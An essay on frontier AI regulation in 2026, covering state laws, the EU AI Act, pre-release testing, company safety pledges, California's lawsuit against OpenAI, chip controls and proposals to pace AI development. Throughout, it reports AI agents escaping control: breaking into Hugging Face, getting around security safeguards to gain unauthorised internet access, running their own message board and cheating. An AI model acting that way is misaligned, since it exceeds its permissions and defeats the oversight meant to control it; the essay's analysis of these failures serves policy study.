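It is hard to tell whether SB 53 has changed developers' behaviour. They have published the frameworks it requires, but New York's legislature noted in its own bill that the major companies were already doing this voluntarily. The bigger change is that developers can now be fined for breaking their published frameworks. Because they write the frameworks themselves, they have good reason to keep them vague. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework's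 wording was ambiguous.

The fines are small because lawmakers weakened these bills before passing them. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have set fines at up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model. If that computing power cost $1 billion, the maximum fine would have been $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53. The bill would also have required yearly audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. New York's original bill had fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The final version lowered the maximum fine to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and dropped the ban.

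New York forbids large developers to operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026). But the statement mostly covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a company with a dangerous model can file it as easily as any other company.

Enforcement is just beginning. In September, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported that New York's oversight office had made its first full-time appointment. In November, the state's attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026). The large developers will jointly pay the oversight office's costs, so it should be able to hire more people without competing with schools and hospitals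 for state money.

### Independent audits

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits. From 1 January 2028, every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue must hire an independent auditor each year to check its compliance (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026). The maximum fines are the same as New York's. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on what auditors can see and what the company must publish afterwards.

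A compliance audit checks a company's conduct against its obligations, including its own framework. It could catch a company that promises monitoring and doesn't do it, but a company with a weak framework could pass easily. Audits also happen only once a year, while leading companies release new models every few months.

No frontier developer has yet had an audit under this law, so the best evidence comes from other industries. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution, and those firms routinely reported readings just under the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a randomised experiment that changed this arrangement for some of the factories. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other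 inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors became 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it was not, and the factories reduced their pollution.

Illinois lets each company pick its own auditor, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. AI auditors might behave better, because their reputations are worth more and the whole industry is watching them. The state could test this cheaply by having a second team repeat part of each audit.

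### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act covers more companies and has much heavier penalties. Since 2 August 2025, anyone who puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to document it, publish a summary of its training data and follow EU copyright law. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

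The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand access to a model, order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, but it did not propose changing the dates for general-purpose models.

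A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply with the Act. Companies that sign it agree to file a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, even if no one is hurt. This rule fits the Hugging Face breach far better than the American definitions do. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and find another way to show that they do.

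The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, so there is little record to judge. It might hesitate to use the strongest of them, because withdrawing a leading American model would hurt the European firms that depend on it and could bring retaliation. The Act also has less influence over a model that its developer does not offer in Europe, as was the case with Mythos at first.

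### Testing before release

Government testers can sometimes find a problem before a model reaches the public. This testing is done by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, in the US and by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain. Both depend on agreements with companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with CAISI since 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May.

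A month later President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, agencies develop a classified test of how good models are at hacking, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer choose those partners together. The order states that none of this authorises a compulsory licence or permit for new models.

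The government and the leading companies agreed on the details at the White House in early August. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government has not published them, which has annoyed smaller AI companies. Secrecy makes sense for the hacking tests, since publishing a test would help attackers and let developers train for it. Secrecy is harder to justify for the rules on who takes part and what happens afterwards.

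Testers who find a danger can warn the developer and advise their government, but they cannot block a release. Their warnings sometimes work. In 2025 the American centre found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. The British institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. But this took its experts about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. The companies were clearly improving their safeguards, though nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to the institute.

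A company could fix these problems cheaply and had good reason to do so. A harder test would be a case in which a company should hold back a finished model for six months while competitors release theirs.

The US government can also act outside the voluntary system. In June, ten days after the order ruled out compulsory licensing under its review, the government imposed the restriction that led Anthropic to switch off its two most capable models. The restriction was quick and effective, but blunt, because American customers lost access too.

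Pre-release review would have missed the worst incident of the year, the Hugging Face breach, because the research model behind most of it was still in testing inside OpenAI. State laws cover internal use a little better. New York, for example, requires large developers to send a state office a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use.

### What companies promise

A company safety framework is a set of conditional promises. For example, if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, the company promises not to release it until certain safeguards are in place. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies pledged to publish these frameworks, and four more joined later. METR counted 12 companies that had published one by December 2025.

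In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, and 16 companies had signed by the end of 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic check of whether companies keep such commitments. It scores each company against a detailed rubric, using public evidence. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about 50%. On protecting model weights from theft, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A company that protected its weights well but did not disclose this would also have scored zero, so the results partly measure openness.

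The *AI Safety Index*, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, assesses how good companies' practices are as well as whether they keep their promises. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI much smarter than people. The grades predate all the incidents of 2026, including the discovery that OpenAI's agents were running their own message board by May.

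Companies can also rewrite their promises. Anthropic originally committed not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. In February 2026 it replaced this commitment with regular risk reports, arguing that the world would be no safer if it stopped alone while others carried on. The argument is reasonable for a single company, but the change removed the best-known promise to stop in the year when a reason to stop seemed most likely to arise.

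The newest commitments are in a White House accord on AI safety that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83*. They signed it ten weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, give their oversight staff enough authority, have outsiders assess their controls, and have an independent board committee review progress. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that frontier models are too complex for outsiders to examine easily.

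METR's six-day investigation at OpenAI is evidence against that last point, although it depended on the company letting the researchers in. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the accord as a path towards self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but acknowledges that it leaves questions unanswered. The accord's main advantage is speed, since Illinois' audits will not begin until more than a year after the companies promised theirs. If the signatories have published their assessors' findings by then, the law may have little to add, but the record of the 2023 commitments suggests that only some will publish them.

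### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. His main accusations are that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, and that it is a "public nuisance" because it develops dangerous models without adequate safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In law, a public nuisance is someone who interferes with rights the whole community shares. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from those practices. OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out for a problem every major AI company has identified, and that it has been open about the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

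*California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, says that Bonta relies on California's general law against unfair business practices and on its nuisance law. The case therefore does not depend on the new AI laws, which supports the view of Tucker and colleagues, described earlier, that existing liability rules can apply to this kind of failure.

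Through its investigation, the government, which can demand documents, also seems to have learned of many more incidents than OpenAI disclosed voluntarily. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The two totals may be based on different definitions.

Liability is supposed to deter carelessness by making it expensive, and the size of the penalty in this case depends on what counts as a violation. Each of the two OpenAI entities that Bonta is suing faces a penalty of $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 incidents counted once, the total would be $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. But California courts can also count each misleading statement as a violation. In a case over Johnson & Johnson's pelvic mesh implants, they counted about 240,000 violations and imposed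 a penalty of $302 million. A court order could matter more than either sum, because it could specify how OpenAI must isolate and monitor its agents.

A court may take a long time to decide the OpenAI case. California local governments sued paint companies in 2000, claiming that lead paint was a public nuisance, and settled for $305 million in 2019. Even if the OpenAI case took a tenth as long, the verdict would concern models several generations old.

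The threat of a lawsuit works sooner, and companies are aware of it. Duball notes that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Plaintiffs in a class action also accuse OpenAI of breaking California's computer fraud law and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. But OpenAI announced stricter isolation and monitoring in August, before Bonta had opened an investigation, so the lawsuit can't have caused those changes, though embarrassment or fear of such a suit might have.

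### Chip export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to restrict sales to China of the advanced chips used to train and run AI. The rules apply to chipmakers such as Nvidia and to everyone who resells their products. Few companies can design or make the best chips, so a government can in principle control who gets them, which it cannot do with ideas or published model weights.

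The controls have changed behaviour. Nvidia designed weaker chips for China, and in 2024 the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek said its main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The controls have also created a large black market. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 US prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

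That estimate is too wide to show whether the controls leak only a little or let through enough chips to supply several of that year's largest training runs. Customs officers have trouble finding out because a chip sold legally to a company in Malaysia or Singapore can be shipped on under a false label, and nobody routinely checks where it is a year later.

The policy has also been inconsistent. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China its H200, a far better chip than those it had been allowed to sell there, in return for a quarter of the revenue. The controls target a rival country rather than unsafe practices, so while they may keep Chinese developers further behind, they do nothing to slow an American company that is careless with its own agents. Still, they show that a government can limit access to computing power for years, which matters for any plan to slow AI development.

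### The dispute in Washington

The United States still has no general law on frontier models. Congress has argued throughout 2026 over whether to pass one, and whether that law should override ("preempt") state laws.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, says it would put existing federal programmes into law and allow Congress to override state AI laws for three years. OpenAI published its own proposal for a federal framework the same week (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

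If the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every seven months, as it did for several years, it will grow about 35-fold in three years. If it doubles every four months, it will grow 512-fold. A state that lost its powers for those three years would regain them when agents could complete much longer tasks. How much this matters depends on what federal rules apply in the meantime.

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July with four other members from both parties, is the most developed answer. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes the original bill, which uses the same 10²⁶ threshold as the states but lets officials adjust it. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework and report incidents, and state attorneys general could ask to receive the reports too. The very largest would also need continuing assessment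 by independent organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. Licensing would address part of the problem that Illinois has left open, because an auditor that assessed its clients too favourably could lose its licence.

Other lawmakers want the power to stop a system. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would bring into federal law an idea that California had dropped from SB 1047, and Spangler reports that New York's governor has also said the state could require a "kill switch". The argument for a kill switch is that a developer should not run anything it cannot turn off. Critics of California's version called it technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. They are right about open-weight models, but the objection is much weaker for a model on the developer's own servers. OpenAI shut down the models behind the Hugging Face breach once it understood what they had done,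 but a kill switch would not have given it that understanding, which it had lacked for most of the preceding two months.

By the end of September, Congress was at an impasse. Duball reports that Trump continued to oppose legislation, and that House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had "rendered obsolete" a House task force's principles. The midterm elections in November revived the debate, and the proposals since then differ on who should regulate, how strictly, and through which institution.

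*Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here’s the Mistake to Avoid* (Arnold and Amdur, 2026) argues that Congress, not the states, must take decisive action because AI is now central to national security and foreign relations. This is the strongest reason for a federal law, since California cannot negotiate with China, see classified intelligence or control exports. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), the libertarian Cato Institute’s response to a framework proposed by Senator Maria Cantwell, adds an economic reason. It argues that a federal law is worth having only if it replaces state laws, because a patchwork of rules is costly, confusing and self-defeating.

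The states' best reply is that they acted and Congress did not. The patchwork is also less of a problem for frontier models than for most technologies. California, New York and Illinois copied much of one another's laws, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that together they amount to roughly a national framework. A developer that reports within 72 hours meets all three states' reporting deadlines, and the few companies with revenue above $500 million can afford the lawyers. Cato's worry would be stronger if another twenty states passed laws with different definitions, or if states started regulating small firms.

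*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity* (Londono 2026), from Cato, argues for light regulation, partly on practical grounds. Many members of the new Congress want heavy regulation, but the president does not, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A modest law that deals with the main concerns without holding back innovation would therefore be better than an ambitious one that never takes effect. California's experience with SB 1047 supports this, since the state got a frontier AI law only after removing most of what the governor had objected to. Supporters of light regulation can also point out that badly designed rules are hard to repeal, and that delaying AI does harm too, for example when patients wait longer for a better diagnosis.

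This case has a weakness: it assumes the president's position won't change. Trump's administration began by opposing almost any constraint on AI, but by the autumn it was asking companies to accept audits. Another serious incident could change what he is willing to sign, and a light law passed before then might make Congress think it had done enough.

In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) call for a new expert agency. They compare current policy to software that has been patched so often that each new feature takes longer to add than the last. Governments keep applying laws written for other industries to AI, as California did when it used nuisance law against OpenAI, and they never dealt with the data brokers, cloud companies and app stores on which AI now depends. An agency with its own engineers could update rules without waiting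 for Congress, but it would take time to build. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and it opened a year later, which is fast for a new agency but slow compared with the pace of AI. Governments could write a few quick rules and still make the deeper reforms, though writing quick rules tends to weaken the political will for those reforms.

### Which levers can stop something

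Most of the levers now in use produce information. Only a few let an official prevent or halt anything.

| Lever | Whom it binds | Start | What officials can do about a dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | January 2026 | Sue over missing reports, false statements or a broken framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers | January 2027 | The same, and act against large developers that have not filed a disclosure statement |
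| Illinois' audits | Large frontier developers | January 2028 | Read the results and sue over violations |
| US and UK testing | Companies that agree to it | Already running | Warn the developer and advise the government |
| White House accord | Six signatories | September 2026 | Nothing beyond persuasion |
| EU AI Act | Developers that offer models in the EU | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 | Fine the developer, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
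| California's lawsuit | OpenAI | November 2026 | Ask a court to order changes |
| Chip export controls | Chipmakers and resellers | October 2022 | Block sales and prosecute smugglers |

A judge still needs evidence that something is wrong before ordering changes, as does the Commission before recalling a model. But the powers that can stop something apply to sales, releases or past conduct, and they take weeks or years to use. The ExploitGym run that set off OpenAI's security monitor in June was an internal test, so it fell into none of these categories. Even if OpenAI had forwarded the alert to officials in Sacramento, Washington and Brussels that afternoon, none of them would have had an established procedure for ordering the company to end the run, and only OpenAI's own staff could have ended it in time.

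## Plans to slow AI development

Any AI company can end its own test run or postpone its next model, but slowing the whole industry is much harder because a company that holds back alone may fall behind. Plans for pacing, which means slowing AI progress on purpose, therefore have to give rivals a reason to hold back together.

### Why nobody wants to slow down first

Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, thinks the leading companies see their position as a kind of prisoner's dilemma (Martin, *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*). In this game, each player does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to slow down or race. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for A, then for B.

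| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If company B slows down, company A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 1, although both would prefer 3. A promise to slow down doesn't change this, because each company would still do best by breaking it.

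Suppose inspectors have a two-in-three chance of catching a company that secretly races, early enough for its rival to start racing too. The cheating company gets 4 if they miss it and 1 if they catch it, for an average of 2. Its rival averages about 0.7.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0.7, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0.7 | 1, 1 |

If B slows down, A now does best by slowing down as well. If *q* is the chance of detection, cheating is worth 4 − 3*q* to A on average, less than the 3 A gets from slowing down whenever *q* is above one in three. Inspections can therefore work even if they miss many violations and nobody fines cheaters.

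But if one company races, the other's best response is still to race, so verification makes a slowdown possible but doesn't guarantee it. With these numbers, each company should slow down only if it thinks there is at least a 25% chance that the other will.

The dilemma also depends on what the players believe. A company that expected any race to end in disaster would slow down whatever its rivals did. One that expected to win safely has more reason to race, and investors push it to do so. Martin notes that in September both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell after their leaders called for a slowdown.

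Companies in one country at least have a government that can inspect and punish them all. Countries have nobody above them to do so.

### What 1,171 employees asked for

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,171 signatures. It warns that automated AI research could speed up progress until people can't understand or control the resulting systems. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools to coordinate a slowdown. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

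The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down yet. The statement sets no speed limit, date or test for when to use the tools, and it does not commit the signatories' employers to anything. This probably helped it attract people who disagree about a great deal, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division; and Boaz Barak, who is fairly optimistic about alignment.

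Some signatories wanted more than the statement called for. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that the world must coordinate to slow the race, and John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. The statement is good evidence that concern about speed reaches the top of the industry, but because it is not a poll, it cannot show how many employees disagree.

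### Amodei's three steps

Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) went further and called for companies to slow the improvement of their models, for two reasons. One is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. METR's later assessment of Anthropic broadly supports this claim, with the uncertainties described earlier.

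The other reason is the Hugging Face breach. It did little harm, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a capable agent goes wrong. Researchers can learn a lot about this from today's models, so he believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

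His plan has three steps:

- Each frontier company takes in embedded evaluators, outside safety assessors who work inside the company with access like an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, partly because competition law can prevent rivals from agreeing to hold back.
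- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to embedded evaluators. So although the essay called for slower progress, it did not bind the company to slow down.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei also ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. He thought a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Shared testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country able to deter the other.

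### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible American law. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises its five principles:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed organisations test every frontier model. The government can block its release, and also its training or internal use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
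- All frontier companies give embedded evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
- A speed limit prevents "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without people intervening or understanding the process.
- The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

Power over internal use would close the gap that the ExploitGym run exposed, since officials could have ordered OpenAI to end the run if they had known about it. Amodei wants a well-defined process so that such decisions are not arbitrary or secret. The AI Futures Project supports the power too, but Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, still expects disputes over judgement calls because the science of assessing these risks is immature.

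Amodei also wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points, but considers even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate".

### How a speed limit would work

The proposed speed limit is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. It could still use older models for this. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

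In the earlier example of AI self-improvement, each generation of AI doubles the speed of research, and each advance takes the same amount of work. A generation that would take six months with the newest model's help takes seven if the company has to rely on the previous model for the first two months, because it works at half speed during that time. With the same two-month wait, a later generation that would have taken one and a half months takes two and a half. The wait adds 17% in the first case and 67% in the second, so it slows progress most when progress is fastest.

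Lifland estimates the effects with a much more detailed model:

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide ranges. The estimates for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small model improvement. They also come from a group whose forecasts earlier in 2026 badly underestimated how much AI was speeding up research.

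The assumption about small improvements matters because Amodei's rule covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities. A company could divide one large improvement into five small ones and never have to wait. It could also break the rule unnoticed, since outsiders cannot see which model its researchers use. Embedded evaluators could check the records, which is one reason the speed limit depends on them.

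Amodei is more hopeful than Lifland about an industry-wide block on models that become more capable without becoming safer. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies devote to AI research and development. Computing power is easier to measure than safety, but inspectors would have to distinguish research from ordinary business. That could be difficult because similar coding work can serve a customer or help build the next model.

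### What the companies have done

Within a day of Amodei's September essay, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed that AI should slow down, according to Martin. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said his company would do the same, ABC News reports.

In September, OpenAI then took the more costly step of delaying training of its most powerful models, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The company also paused testing of these models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

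On the day Amodei's second essay came out, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold. As Reece (2026) notes in *Today's AI safety posts*, Amodei is more concerned with how fast AI advances, while OpenAI's leaders are more concerned with how much smarter than people it becomes.

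The proposal suggests perplexity as a measure of progress. Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss, so it doesn't capture improvements made after pretraining. Constantin also notes that the proposal doesn't set a first threshold, name an inspector, or specify a penalty. It will not slow AI development until someone supplies these.

Anthropic has taken three steps since September. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff had begun receiving employee-like access. The company is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture. It has postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. And it is trying out a 14-day waiting period for each new model that advances the frontier.

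*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei calls the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because Anthropic's other research continues. Both could be right, since the delay may set Anthropic back considerably against its competitors while hardly changing when the world gets dangerous AI.

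The delay is also small compared with the recent acceleration. AP (2026) reported, from METR's assessment, that the pace of progress had doubled. At that pace, even if Anthropic stopped completely for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old pace.

### Guests or inspectors

Every stage of Amodei's plan depends on outsiders finding out what AI companies are really doing. He compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but AI companies, unlike banks, can ask their evaluators to leave.

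*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has over it, and METR lacks the independence that the law requires of a financial auditor. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

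METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic supports part of this criticism. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable in a plan to slow AI down, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's word.

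Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, which should help with staffing. The investment will do less to make evaluators independent, because Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are not yet any standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they report it, nor a settled way to fund them.

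Legal authority would not be enough either. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors at the US Federal Reserve. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had seen many of the problems but had not acted forcefully enough. Embedded evaluators could likewise report a message board full of cheating agents, and nobody might act on the report.

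### Losing to China, or buying too little time

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms of September's White House accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The administration is considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, but it does not want the United States to lose its edge over China. If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones did not, the most capable AI might end up with a government that Washington trusts even less than it trusts the companies.

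Amodei replies that the United States can slow down and keep its lead if it also hampers China. He would block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, stop Chinese companies from using foreign data centres remotely, protect model weights from theft, and crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Slower American progress would also leave Chinese developers with less to copy. But chip smuggling shows that such controls can be evaded, and a slowdown of several months could use up most of a lead of only months.

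Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same short lead. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. No domestic policy can provide that much time, he concludes, so the United States needs a deal with China.

He would start by pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that America is serious. Negotiations would follow. If they failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, sees great benefits in the technology, and believes companies can build it safely.

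Much of this disagreement is about how long alignment will take, which nobody can measure. American companies might manage most of the slowdown by themselves if alignment takes a year or two, but Amodei's domestic measures are far too short if it takes ten.

An early pause has an advantage even if alignment turns out to be easier. In the two-player example, each side slows down only if it thinks the other is likely enough to do so, and a pause that requires real sacrifice is more convincing than a speech. The pause could be short, since companies could resume within weeks if China did not respond. But Chinese officials would need some way to confirm that it was real, and satellite photographs of a data centre cannot show whether its computers are training a model or answering customers' questions.

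### Suspicion of the companies, and of pacing itself

Amodei's position in the market gives people a reason to doubt him, because a market leader has an obvious interest in rules that keep every company in its current place. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), the political communication scholar Dave Karpf agrees that commercial races make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning this one and preparing to sell shares. The company has since gone public.

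Whether pacing would help Anthropic depends more on the rule than on Amodei's motives. The 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier, so it slows the leader most and lets followers catch up. Compulsory testing favors large companies, because a $20 million test is a minor expense for a company worth a trillion dollars but could bankrupt a start-up. A law could avoid much of this by exempting smaller companies, as some state rules do by applying only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Amodei agrees with Karpf that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

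Emre Kazim raises a different objection in SiliconANGLE's *Pacing AI won’t solve the governance gap* (2026), which is that slower progress does not by itself create oversight. He argues that companies can accept verification, revealing more of what they do, and still compete on speed, whereas pacing would require them to do less of what makes them money. Kazim would pursue international agreements but not make safety depend on them.

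The events of July support him. OpenAI briefly stopped its cybersecurity tests early that month, but its leaders still did not understand what they were dealing with. Agents broke into Hugging Face within a week of the restart. A six-month stop would not have helped if nobody had used it to investigate.

Verification is also weak without any restraint, because evaluators who need eleven weeks to assess a company can fall behind if it releases a new model every two months. Restraint and verification therefore depend on each other more than Kazim's argument suggests.

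### What a treaty would count, inspect and enforce

Lifland names two possible international deals. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's own proposal, is an agreement between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. The other, which Lifland calls Plan S, is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty published in November 2025. Aaron Scher and colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit long worried about superintelligence.

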